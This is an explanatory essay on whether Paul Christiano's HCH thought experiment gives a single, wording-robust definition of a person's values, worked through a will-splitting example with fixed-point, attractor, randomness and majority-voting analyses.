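# Determinacy and framing sensitivity of HCH as a definition of a person's values

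## What is HCH, and why might it define a person's values?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about how a person would answer a question with as much help as they wanted from copies of themselves. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), introduced it under that name in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he were asked it and had the same machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

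Christiano had AI training in mind, and HCH has since served mostly as an idealized target for it. But he also called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what a person would conclude after thinking the matter through. If a person's values are whatever he would judge good after such thought, then HCH also defines his values. A definition should pick something out, though, and it isn't obvious that HCH gives a single answer, even to a question as ordinary as how to write a will.

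### A small tree

Suppose Hugh has $600,000 to leave. His sister will need care for the rest of her life, and he has helped look after a nature reserve for years. He asks how to split the estate between the two.

A node is one copy of Hugh working on one question for a fixed time. The Hugh at the top node reads the question and sends out two smaller ones, "What will my sister's care cost?" and "What would the reserve do with the money?" The copy who gets the care question splits it into the price of a year's care and the number of years she is likely to need it. Two more copies look these up and reply "$30,000" and "fifteen", so he multiplies them and sends up $450,000. The copy working on the reserve reports that a neighbouring marsh is for sale at $200,000, and that the breeding birds will probably leave if someone drains it. Her care and the marsh would together cost $650,000, but the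 top Hugh has only $600,000. He can ask more questions, such as "What do I owe my sister?" or "Would half the marsh do?", but at some point he has to weigh her care against the reserve and write an answer. If he writes "$450,000 for her care, $150,000 for the reserve", that is HCH's answer.

No single Hugh in this story saw all of it. The one who looked up care fees never heard about the marsh.

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more everyday example of a tree in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. You decide where to go on holiday by having one copy of yourself check flight prices, another check climates and another check travel restrictions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) record a single node's work as the question Q, then each sub-question with its reply, from (Q₁, A₁) to (Qₖ, Aₖ), and finally the answer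 A. The order matters because Hugh sees each reply before he chooses his next sub-question, so an alarming figure for care costs may affect what he asks about the reserve, or whether he asks about it at all.

For a node, replies arrive instantly. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, describes this as time freezing for the node while its copies work. The scheme needs this because, if sub-questions used up real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the top node's own allotment, and the copies would add much less than they seem to. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied this way of breaking up questions, makes the same point and adds that the freeze is hard to arrange with real people, since workers can keep thinking while their clocks are stopped.

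### What someone has to fix first

Nobody can run "Hugh's HCH" on the description so far, even in imagination, because too much of it is blank.

Someone has to choose the person, the time each node gets, and the size of the messages. Ought works with fifteen minutes per worker. In an earlier sketch of the same idea, Christiano gave himself a few days and let each question or answer be a computer file of up to a gigabyte. A Hugh with fifteen minutes and a paragraph of text can barely take in a summary of his sister's condition, while a Hugh with several days and a gigabyte can go through her medical records and ring her doctor.

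Another question is how deep the tree goes. Ought writes f(x, n) for a process that handles a task x with at most n calls to the human worker, and treats HCH as the limit where n is unbounded. Any actual tree has a bound, so it needs a rule for dividing up the calls. In Ought's scheme, each node has a budget, assigns part of it to each sub-question and gets back any calls the copy didn't use. Hugh therefore also has to decide how to divide his budget. If he assigns nearly all of it to the cost of care, the case for the reserve will be poorly developed. A tree with ten sub-questions per node and ten levels already has more than a billion Hughs.

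The remaining unspecified parts of the definition are Hugh's starting conditions, meaning his state, surroundings, tools, time and instructions when a node begins. Christiano holds these constant across nodes, so each node runs through the same few days of Hugh's life with a different question. Hugh in one node therefore can't remember what he learned in another, and nodes can share information only through messages.

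The name "HCH" has covered two versions, which differ in how the nodes may communicate. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes "weak" HCH, in which questions go down the tree and answers come back up, from "strong" HCH, in which nodes can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory. According to Zhu, Christiano had come to mean the strong version, while most other people still meant the weak one. The weak version is enough here, since it is simpler and already raises the problems about determinacy.

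HCH is a family of processes, so two people who both appeal to "what Hugh's HCH would say" may mean different things unless they agree on the settings.

### Why call it enlightened judgment?

Defining values by way of reflection is older than HCH. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano supposes that some utility function (a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is) probably describes his preferences, but admits that he certainly doesn't know it and that it may have no simple statement. So he defines it indirectly:

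U(w) = the score I would give to world w at the end of an idealized process of reflection.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy of specifying how to find a goal, rather than the goal itself, "indirect normativity." Christiano (2012) worked out one version in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he did think it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, a standard he intended to be low.

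The weakness of all such definitions is that "idealized process of reflection" could mean almost anything. HCH specifies a procedure, whereas coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to look to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, describes the hoped-for result and leaves open how to reach it. HCH's precision is useful because a critic can ask what the procedure would do with a particular will. It still leaves open whether the result deserves to count as enlightened.

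One reason to expect the result to be enlightened is the amount of thinking that goes into it. Zhu presents HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic if he thought about it for arbitrarily long. One copy of the person makes some progress, writes it down and passes it to another copy, who takes it further. A chain of copies that each think briefly can then stand in for one person who thinks for a long time. Several chains can stand in for a team, and teams of teams for a corporation, until the tree could do the mental work of an economy the size of the United States.

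This argument is weaker than it seems. A man who spends ten years on a question changes, gaining habits and sympathies that he couldn't fully write down. In a chain of Hughs, each one starts as Hugh is today and gets only what the last one wrote. This hardly matters for sums or care fees, but it might matter a lot for deciding what a sister is owed. HCH is therefore closer to the pooled judgment of a great many present-day Hughs than to the judgment of one Hugh who has grown wise. Someone who wants a definition of Hugh's values, rather than those of the man he might become, could fairly count that as a merit.

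HCH might also define Hugh's values because Hugh makes all the judgments in it. Christiano and colleagues point out that their training method, which builds up a model by having a person coordinate copies of it, has no outside measure of a "good" answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the replies, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. In the will example, the figures $450,000, $200,000 and $600,000 don't determine which good use should get less than it needs. Hugh decides that when he writes the last line, and the Hughs lower down contribute to it when they decide what is worth reporting. The researchers replaced the person with a hand-written program and chose tasks with known solutions, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, so the paper's experiments don't test the claim about values, which rests only on the structure of the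 procedure.

Christiano endorsed HCH only guardedly. He granted in the same post that it had "plenty of problems" and claimed only that he knew of nothing better.

### Asking outright, or reading values off decisions

There are two ways to get Hugh's values out of HCH. One is to ask directly, "What do I value, and how much?" The other is to ask repeatedly what to do and infer the values from the answers.

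Arbital's essay draws a similar contrast. Christiano defines two functions, U, which scores whole worlds, and U′, which scores actions by how good a person would judge them to be after an idealized process of reflection. He suspects that U′ may be easier to define. Possible worlds are vast, and to judge them well a person might have to think for so long that he became someone very different, whereas actions are "close to home". To guide an AI's choices, the reflection behind U′ also needs to be only as wise as the AI, because a consequence that the AI can't foresee wouldn't have affected its choice anyway.

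That is a good reason to prefer practical questions if the aim is to act well, but they have a drawback for defining values. The answer "$450,000 for her care" mixes what Hugh cares about with what he believes. He may put his sister first, or he might care about the marsh just as much and think that another donor will turn up. To tell these apart, one would have to ask HCH many variants of the question (care costs half as much; no other donor exists; the marsh is twice the size) and look for weights that fit all the answers.

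Asking HCH outright avoids having to infer Hugh's values from decisions, but it assumes that he can say what they are. Some people can't or won't, even though they make decisions in a recognisable way. The two methods can also disagree. HCH might answer that the reserve matters to Hugh as much as his sister's comfort does, but answer the practical question by leaving the reserve nothing. Anyone who defines Hugh's values by HCH would then have to say which kind of answer counts, and Christiano's short description of HCH doesn't settle it.

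### Determinacy, robustness and correctness

"Does HCH give one answer?" runs together several things that can come apart.

HCH is determinate if fixing every setting, including the exact wording of the question, also fixes its answer or the probability of each possible answer. For example, it might always return "$450,000 for her care, $150,000 for the reserve", or it might return that split with a probability of 70% and an even split with a probability of 30%. HCH is robust to a change in the question's wording if its answer stays the same. Suppose someone retypes the question and mentions the reserve before the sister. If the sister's share drops to $300,000, HCH isn't robust to that change, even though each version of the question still has exactly one answer. An answer is correct if it matches what Hugh really values, assuming there is a fact about what he values.

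A process can have any one of these without the others:

- It is determinate and nothing more if each exact wording yields a single split, but the splits jump about as the wording changes and none of them fits what Hugh cares about.
- It is robust and nothing more if the definition allows two answers, everything to the sister or everything to the reserve, and allows the same two however anyone words the question or divides it up, while Hugh really wants neither.
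- It is correct by luck if it happens to return the split that fits his values, when a slightly different wording, or another solution of the same definition, would have returned something else.

Correctness is the hardest of these to check when the question is about values. One of Ought's examples is the question "What is 351 × 5019?", where a copy of the worker might handle 300 × 5019. The product is 1,761,669 whatever the copies do, so anyone can check their answer, and if two ways of splitting up the sum give different products, at least one contains a mistake. There is no such check for Hugh's will. If HCH *defines* his values, there can't be one, because whatever HCH returns is then correct by definition. We can still examine whether it returns anything definite, and whether its answer depends on things that shouldn't matter. It would be strange to hold that Hugh's values favour his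 sister by $150,000 more when her name comes first. *On the limits of idealized values* also counts indeterminacy among the main problems for the broader view that what a person values is what he would endorse under ideal conditions.

Five things could make the answer about the will vary. The first two in this list bear on determinacy, and the rest on robustness.

- **Several solutions:** the definition asks only that the machine's answers match the ones Hugh gives when he uses it (J = R[J], in Christiano's notation), and more than one machine might pass that test.
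- **Chance:** the same Hugh, with the same question and the same machine, might settle on a different split if the process ran again.
- **Wording:** "How much should my sister get?" and "How much should I give up for the reserve?" concern the same money, but Hugh may not treat them alike.
- **Decomposition:** a Hugh who starts with what care costs may end up somewhere else than a Hugh who starts with what he owes to whom.
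- **Starting conditions:** a node that begins just after Hugh has visited his sister may weigh things differently from one that begins after a morning at the reserve.

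## Does the recursive definition have exactly one solution?

In the will example, the answer was built from the bottom up, but the definition of HCH doesn't specify an order of work. It requires only that the machine's answers match the ones Hugh gives with its help. At least one machine always meets this condition, but there can be many, and some are terrible.

Christiano stated the condition in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, the sketch in which he gave himself a few days and gigabyte files. It starts from an answer function J, a black box that reads a file containing a question and immediately writes a file containing an answer. Its answers need not be sensible. Suppose Hugh has J on his computer and is asked every possible question, each time from the same starting conditions. The answers he writes form another answer function, R[J]. If J gives $3,000 as the cost of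 a year's care, Hugh's answer will probably leave his sister too little, unless he notices that the figure is absurd.

Some boxes J are fixed points, meaning that J = R[J]. Hugh consults the box, does his own thinking, and writes what the box would have written. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection leaves Hugh's views unchanged. HCH is one such fixed point.

### Why there is at least one solution

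Christiano gets existence from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. There are finitely many questions and answers. The number of possible files of up to a gigabyte has about 2.4 billion digits, but it is finite.
2. J may answer at random, so it consists of a probability for every answer to every question. That makes J a point in a space with a finite (if enormous) number of dimensions. The set of all such points is bounded, includes its own edges and is convex, which means that any mixture of two answer functions is also an answer function. R takes each point of this set to another point of the same set.
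3. R is continuous. In a few days Hugh can make only so many calls. The chance of any particular run of questions and replies is a product of J's probabilities for those replies and Hugh's probabilities for asking those questions. Adding up the runs that end in a given answer gives a polynomial in J's probabilities, so a slight change in J changes R[J] only slightly. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the same expansion for computer programs that consult a randomized oracle a limited number of times.
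4. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous map from a set like this into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

Brouwer's theorem is easy to see for a single yes-or-no question. Let p be the machine's chance of replying "yes". The graph of Hugh's chance of answering "yes" against p starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Each meeting point is a solution, because Hugh and the machine have the same chance of answering "yes" there. But the graph could meet the diagonal several times. If Hugh asks the machine three times and goes with the majority, for example, there are solutions at 0, 1/2 and 1. The theorem doesn't limit the number of solutions or give a reason to prefer one.

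### Four ways for Hugh to consult himself

Suppose the question is "Should the reserve get anything?" and Hugh starts by putting that very question to the machine.

If the machine replies "yes" with probability p and Hugh copies its reply, he also says "yes" with probability p, so every p from 0 to 1 is a solution. A machine that always replies "yes" satisfies the definition of HCH, and so does one that always replies "no" or one that replies "yes" 37% of the time. The definition doesn't constrain the answer, because no Hugh works it out himself.

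If the reply is "yes" with probability p, a Hugh who always reverses it says "yes" with probability 1 − p. The definition requires these to be equal, so p must be 1/2. Neither "always yes" nor "always no" is a solution, so the existence proof needs random machines. The solution is unique, but a finite tree may never get near it, however many levels it has. If the Hugh at the bottom says "yes", the answer alternates at each level above him, so the top answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

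A more reasonable Hugh relies only partly on the machine. Suppose he decides for himself 60% of the time, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, and otherwise copies the reply. If the reply is "yes" with probability p, he says "yes" with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. The recursive definition requires these two probabilities to be equal, so the only solution is p = 0.5. Here a finite tree does approach the solution as it gets deeper. The table gives the chance of "yes" at each level when the bottom Hugh always says "yes".

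| Levels above the bottom | Copying | Reversing | Partial reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.532 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.513 |

If the bottom Hugh says "no", partial reliance gives 0, 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and 0.487 at successive levels. Each level leaves 40% of the previous level's error, so the starting answer hardly matters after a few levels.

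Christiano described the worst case, in which an answer V, a "virus", makes whoever reads it answer V to whatever question he is working on. If J returns V to every question, then Hugh consults J and also writes V. The equation J = R[J] holds, and HCH's advice on the will is V. Christiano thought this outcome unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anything, and there may be no text that affects him this way. Christiano worried more about answers that spread through related questions without copying themselves exactly.

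An imperfect virus can survive if each Hugh makes enough calls. Suppose V infects a reader 90% of the time, and let p be the chance that a Hugh writes V. If each Hugh makes one call, his chance of writing V is 0.9p, which equals p only when p = 0, so the virus dies out. If he makes two calls and either reply can infect him, his chance is 1 − (1 − 0.9p)², which equals p when p = 0 or p = 80/81. Asking more questions usually makes a Hugh better informed, but it also gives him more chances to be infected.

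### Questions that never loop back

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano's LessWrong repost of the original, a reader called cousin_it suspected that the process had many fixed points, some of them weird. One of his examples was a universal answer much like the virus. In another, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that no one can communicate the proof. This second example works like the copying Hugh, except that the copied answer includes a reason for giving no proof. A Hugh who trusts the machine because it has thought longer than he has can pass on "yes, but I can't explain why" forever, even if nobody in the chain has seen a proof.

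Christiano agreed that unless the queries are well-founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", where H is the human. He added that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right answer on its own.

Queries are well-founded if every chain of sub-questions ends. If there are finitely many possible files, an endless chain must eventually repeat a question, so ruling out loops is enough. Uniqueness then follows by induction, starting from the questions on which Hugh consults nobody.

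Suppose two answer functions, J and J′, both satisfy the equation. On a leaf, Hugh's answer can't depend on the machine, so J and J′ both give whatever he would say unaided, with the same probabilities. Now take a question Q and suppose J and J′ agree on everything Hugh might ask while working on it. His first sub-question is the same in both cases, the reply has the same probabilities, so does his next sub-question, and so on to his answer. J and J′ therefore agree on Q too. It follows that they agree on every question, because if they didn't, there would be a lowest question on which they disagreed, and they would agree on everything Hugh might ask while working on it.

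The proof establishes a single distribution of answers, but that distribution may still be spread over many different splits of the estate. The proof needs the no-loops condition only for questions that a Hugh could reach from the top one, so indeterminate answers about chess don't affect Hugh's will as long as no Hugh working on it asks about chess.

### What well-foundedness costs

Hugh has to prevent loops, and he can do this only through what he writes in his messages. Richard Kennaway, another commenter under the post, asked how the recursion could ever stop if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, since his copy would do the same. A commenter called Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the ones he can't. Hugh could also send down a count of how finely he has already divided the problem, or the full list of questions so far, so that a copy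 can notice when A has led to B, B to C, and C back to A. Kennaway concluded that Hugh must ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. He doubted that this would gain anything except speed, but speed is most of what Hugh needs, because he has only a few days.

The budgets that Ought describes secure a unique solution for each budget n. If the number of remaining calls is part of the question, then "Should the reserve get anything? (9 calls left)" and the same words with "(8 calls left)" are different questions, and no chain can return to an earlier one. But the answer now depends on n. The contrary Hugh gives opposite answers at 9 and 8 if each re-asking uses up one call. Ought treats HCH as what happens when n is unbounded, but the contrary Hugh's answers have no limit as n grows, even though J = R[J] has exactly one solution. The copying Hugh's answers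 do have a limit, but it is whatever the bottom Hugh happened to say. So "the limit of ever larger trees" and "the solution of the equation" are different definitions, which agree for some Hughs and differ for others.

Loops can also be useful. In Christiano's essay, Hugh can settle whether White wins a game of chess by asking about the position after each possible move. Chess positions can recur, however, so a careless Hugh would create a cycle. The equation allows any value for that cycle, but the right result is a draw. He can fix this by including the history of the game in each question. Another technique from the same essay is harder to give up. After searching for the best plan, Hugh asks the machine his original question, "What is the best X?", and switches if the reply is better than what he has found.

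Suppose Hugh's own search finds the best plan with probability ε, equal to one in a million. He ends up with the best plan if either he or the machine finds it. If he and the machine each have probability p of returning that plan, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1. By contrast, a finite chain of n Hughs who each pass on the best plan so far succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it needs about 700,000 Hughs to have a 50% chance.

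Christiano calls this approach dangerous, and we can see why from the same algebra. "Best" here means whatever Hugh prefers when he compares two plans. If he would always find some worthless plan more convincing than a good one, and the search has any chance of turning it up, the loop finds that plan with certainty, so the solution is unique but wrong. Christiano hoped that very close scrutiny could catch such failures. If it couldn't, he would want to restrict attention to well-founded queries, to avoid "the implicit optimization power of a fixed point computation".

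The restriction seems more awkward for questions about values than for chess. What Hugh owes his sister depends partly on what sort of brother he wants to be, and he may not know that until he has thought about what he owes her. People usually handle this by going back and forth between the two questions. In a well-founded tree, one of the Hughs has to stop and answer by intuition, and the rest of the tree builds on his answer.

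### Loops with weak influence

Partial reliance had a loop but still only one solution, because each Hugh gave the machine's reply only partial weight. This generalizes to any R that is a contraction. Take two answer functions, J and J′, find the question on which their probabilities differ most, and let d be the size of that difference. R is a contraction if swapping J for J′ never changes the probabilities of Hugh's answers by more than cd, for some fixed c below 1. If J and J′ are both solutions, the largest change from the swap is exactly d, so d can't be more than cd, and d must be zero. Repeated consultation also converges to this solution from any starting point, at a rate set by c.

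With a yes-or-no question, c is the steepness of the curve. It is 0.4 for partial reliance and 1 for both copying and reversing, so neither copying nor reversing is a contraction. Reversing still has exactly one solution, which shows that being a contraction, though sufficient for a unique solution, is not necessary.

Suppose Hugh makes at most k calls, and a different reply to any one of them shifts the probabilities of his answers by at most a. Replacing J's replies with those of J′ one at a time then shifts the probabilities by at most kad in total, so R is a contraction whenever ka is below 1. If Hugh asks ten sub-questions, this condition requires that a different reply to any one of them shift the probabilities by less than 0.1.

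A contraction guarantees uniqueness by limiting how much Hugh relies on the replies he gets, which conflicts with the point of HCH, that he can rely on work he didn't do himself. When Hugh multiplied $30,000 by fifteen, a reply of $40,000 would certainly have changed his answer, as it should. If R is a contraction with c = 0.4, a reply five levels down can shift the top answer by only about 1%, so most of a deep tree is wasted.

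The two conditions can be combined, because only influence that travels all the way round a loop can stop the definition from having exactly one solution. Hugh can trust his copies completely about care fees if that part of the tree never loops back. Suppose the only loop runs from "What do I owe my sister?" to "What did our parents expect of me?" and back, with one call at each step. If at most 90% of any difference in the reply about his parents carries over to the first answer, and at most 50% of any difference in the reply about his duty carries over to the second, then at most 45% survives the round trip, and the loop has one solution. This looks like the most promising way to get determinacy without banning circular reflection. But Hugh would have to limit his trust in his copies somewhere in the loop, on questions where he might trust his considered judgment most, and nothing in the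 definition makes him do so.

### What happens as the tree gets deeper

If the equation has several solutions, one natural way to select one is to build the tree from the bottom. Hugh consults an arbitrary starting answer function, another Hugh consults the result, and so on. If Hugh and the starting function are deterministic, each level is a fixed look-up table from questions to answers. There are finitely many such tables, so the sequence must eventually settle on one table or enter a cycle, though this could take an extremely long time. The contrary Hugh produces a cycle of length two. If each level instead consulted one of the two levels below it at random, his probability of giving either answer would approach 1/2, with the gap shrinking by roughly 30% a level. But that is a different process, and someone would also have to defend choosing it because it behaves better.

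Exact repetition matters less in practice than attractors, which are sets of texts such that a Hugh who reads one tends to write another from the same set. The wording can change every time while a mood or an assumption persists. For example, very sad messages might form an attractor if reading one tends to make Hugh write another.

Attractors can affect both the questions passed down the tree and the answers passed back up. A Hugh asked about malaria vaccines might first ask about malaria drugs, while a Hugh asked about drugs might first ask about vaccines, so the tree never finishes. In a tree that does finish, every chain ends with a Hugh who asks nothing, but a sad question can still affect the tone of the questions below it. As answers pass back up, Hugh's replies are unlikely to stay within any small set regardless of his question, so it makes more sense to speak of patterns that survive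 each step with some probability. A pattern that survives each step 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of lasting ten levels along a single chain.

Branching changes this. In the earlier example, the virus takes hold of 90% of its readers and each Hugh makes two calls. If each Hugh also has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up with the virus himself, the chance of infection at first nearly doubles at each level. It is still tiny in a shallow tree, but it is above one half after 22 levels and about 97% after 25. The infection-free solution at p = 0 no longer exists, and in the only remaining solution almost every Hugh is infected.

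A pattern this durable is self-repairing, in that when one message strays a little, Hugh's ordinary habits pull the next one back. For example, if he feels guilty about his sister, he may read three reports on her, one of them cheerful, and still write a gloomy summary. Such a pattern probably wouldn't look like a virus, because a string of flashing lights that hypnotizes the reader into copying it fails as soon as someone copies it badly. Nobody has to search for self-repairing patterns or plant them, because Hugh brings them to every node.

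*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of cycles and self-repair in language models. The researchers had several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, paraphrase a text and then their own output, for 15 rounds. Despite the huge number of possible rewordings, the texts settled into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with the text two rounds back, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched among four prompts, alternated between models or raised the randomness. They also altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

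This supports the idea that repeated message-passing can lose variety and resist small disturbances, but the setup differs considerably from HCH. Wang and colleagues think paraphrasing encourages two-step cycles because it is easy to undo. They normally kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, and the cycle weakened when they picked one at random instead. A Hugh who splits a question and combines the replies does something less reversible, and he draws on several messages at once.

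Ordinary thinking is also a repeated process, in which Hugh passes his state of mind to tomorrow's Hugh. If HCH is bound to fall into bad attractors, perhaps his own reflection is too. But a message between nodes carries much less than a memory. The other main difference is that every node is the same man in the same condition, so they all share the same weaknesses and nobody else is there to interrupt. Putting several different people in each node would help with that, but the result would no longer define Hugh's values in particular.

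### The same gap in reflective oracles

Researchers met the same problem in studying computer programs that predict one another. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist, even when the programs include a "liar" that queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. As with the contrary Hugh, the solution is to give each answer half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that every reflective oracle must answer its version of the liar this way.

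Other programs allow more than one consistent oracle. A program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of returning 1 exceeds one half, then returns the reply, can consistently return 1 always, never, or half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. For example, two drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road can both keep left or both keep right, and there is an oracle for each. *Multibit reflective oracles* uses Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's, to prove that a broader kind of oracle exists. If a program runs forever without output, that oracle may fill in the missing probabilities arbitrarily, much as the equation allows any reply from a Hugh who only forwards his question.

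One can still single out a particular oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting one fixed point that all the players know, and they build on a proof that a computation can approximate at least one such oracle ever more closely. The definition of HCH could likewise include a rule for choosing among solutions, such as "start from a machine that returns blank files and keep consulting". That would make HCH determinate wherever the process settles. But if "everything to the sister" and "everything to the reserve" both solve Hugh's equation, the choice between them depends on the rule, and someone would have to explain why that choice should count as Hugh's.

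## How much of the answer is left to chance?

If Hugh's questions never loop, or someone has defended a rule for choosing among the solutions, HCH has a single answer distribution. That distribution may still give "the reserve gets something" a probability of 60% and "the reserve gets nothing" 40%, so a single run of the process could return either answer.

### Where chance gets in

Some of the variation comes from Hugh. Each node runs through the same few days of his life, but "the same" is ambiguous. If it means identical down to the molecule, and physics is deterministic at that scale, Hugh will answer a given question the same way every time. If it means only that he wakes up rested in the same room, with the same memories and computer, small differences in his body or surroundings could change a close decision.

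If there are too many plans to check, Hugh might also tell each copy to pick one at random and report on it. Under the strict reading of "the same", this may not work, because a random-number program that starts from the same clock reading gives every copy the same "random" plan. The earlier search, in which each of a million Hughs had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the best plan, relied on them drawing differently. So whoever writes the definition has to specify whether each node gets a fresh random draw.

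It is harder to tell how much of the answer is left to chance when a predictor stands in for Hugh. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines a variant, HCHᴾ, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. A predictor with imperfect information about Hugh might assign one reply a 70% probability and another 30%, even if the real Hugh would always give the first. Sampling from those probabilities makes Hugh seem undecided when only the prediction is uncertain. Always taking the most probable reply removes the randomness, but then even a 51% guess is treated as certain at every node.

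### Asking an exact copy twice

Suppose every node is an exact deterministic copy, and Hugh asks the machine "What do I owe my sister?" three times to be safe. He gets the same reply each time, word for word, so any mistake appears in all three replies and taking a vote among them can't correct it.

Hugh could get some variety in the answers by writing "copy 1", "copy 2" and so on at the top of the question. Say he tries a thousand labels on "Should the reserve get anything?", and 600 of them produce "yes". This gives a 60–40 split again, although no node involves chance, and the split now reflects how often an irrelevant label changes Hugh's judgment. HCH is still determinate, because the question at the top of the tree has one exact text and so gets one answer. But that answer isn't robust if adding a stray "7" to the question could reverse it.

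A milder version of this occurs when people answer the same question twice. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, asked for a second guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. The gain depends on the guesses differing. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging a person's own estimates helped at first, but after 12 practice trials with feedback, people repeated themselves so closely that it no longer did, while averaging across different people still helped. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found in *The Wisdom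 of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* that averaging many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two from different people.

HCH has no different people to offer. It doesn't have the three-week gap either, because every Hugh starts on the same morning.

### One error in a hundred

Suppose the nodes vary independently. If a hundred of them must all go right, and each does 99% of the time, the whole computation succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A deep tree has far more than a hundred nodes, so the probability would be much lower if every node had to go right.

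Many errors in such a tree would be harmless. If a copy gets the care fees wrong by $500, the will hardly changes. But errors that do get passed on can eventually wipe out the original message. John von Neumann worked this out for computing machinery in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. If a yes-or-no signal starts out right and each step reverses it with probability ε, the chance that it is still right after s steps is

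1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

With ε at 1%, the chance that the final answer matches the first Hugh's opinion is 57% after a hundred steps. This is higher than the 37% chance of no reversals because two reversals cancel out. After three hundred steps the chance of a match is 50.1%, so the first Hugh's opinion has almost no effect on the answer. Von Neumann thought the main danger was that the output would be irrelevant, rather than wrong. HCH would still have a definite answer distribution here, an even split between "yes" and "no", but that split would have nothing to do with Hugh's sister or the marsh.

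### What a majority vote does

The obvious cure is to ask several copies and go with the majority. Suppose three independent copies each say "yes" with probability p. All three say it with probability p³, and exactly two say it with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the chance of a majority for "yes" is

3p² − 2p³.

Three Hughs who each take such a vote can supply the votes for the Hugh above them, and so on up the tree. The table gives the chance of "yes" at each level for four starting points.

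| Levels of voting | From 60% | From 51% | From 49% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 51% | 49% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 52% | 48% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 53% | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 58% | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |

Von Neumann used the same formula for bundles of wires. A starting level above one half moves towards certainty, one below it moves towards zero, and a level of exactly one half does not change.

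Voting works well for sums. If each copy of Hugh multiplies $30,000 by fifteen correctly 60% of the time, five levels of voting make the total fairly reliable. It is less clear what voting achieves for the will. Five levels need 243 Hughs at the bottom, of whom about 146 think the reserve should get something and 97 think it shouldn't. The top answer is "yes" 97% of the time, but this near-certainty comes entirely from counting votes, since no Hugh has given another a reason to change his mind.

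Voting also magnifies small differences in how the copies initially lean. Near an even split, each level multiplies the margin from 50% by about 1.5. If some trivial detail moves the copies from 49% to 51% in favour of the reserve, ten levels of voting raise the chance that the top answer favours the reserve from 8% to 92%. Voting therefore makes a second run much more likely to agree with the first, but it also makes the answer much more sensitive to whatever moved the copies. One could report the 60–40 split instead of voting, but someone would then have to say what a split means for a man who can write only one will.

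With more than two options, the result also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose 40% of the copies leave the reserve nothing, 30% leave it $100,000 and 30% leave it $150,000. In a large vote on whole wills, the will that leaves the reserve nothing wins, but in a large vote on whether to leave it anything, "yes" wins by about 60% to 40%.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters choose between two options, and each is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists competence and independence as the theorem's premises about the voters, and Hugh's copies could easily fail to meet both.

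Suppose one question in ten is misleading to Hugh in particular, and each copy gets those questions wrong 90% of the time and the rest wrong 5% of the time. A single copy then errs on 13.5% of questions, and a majority vote of three copies errs on 10.4%. As the vote grows, the error rate approaches 10%, because a large vote almost always returns the answer a single copy is most likely to give, and on the misleading questions that answer is wrong.

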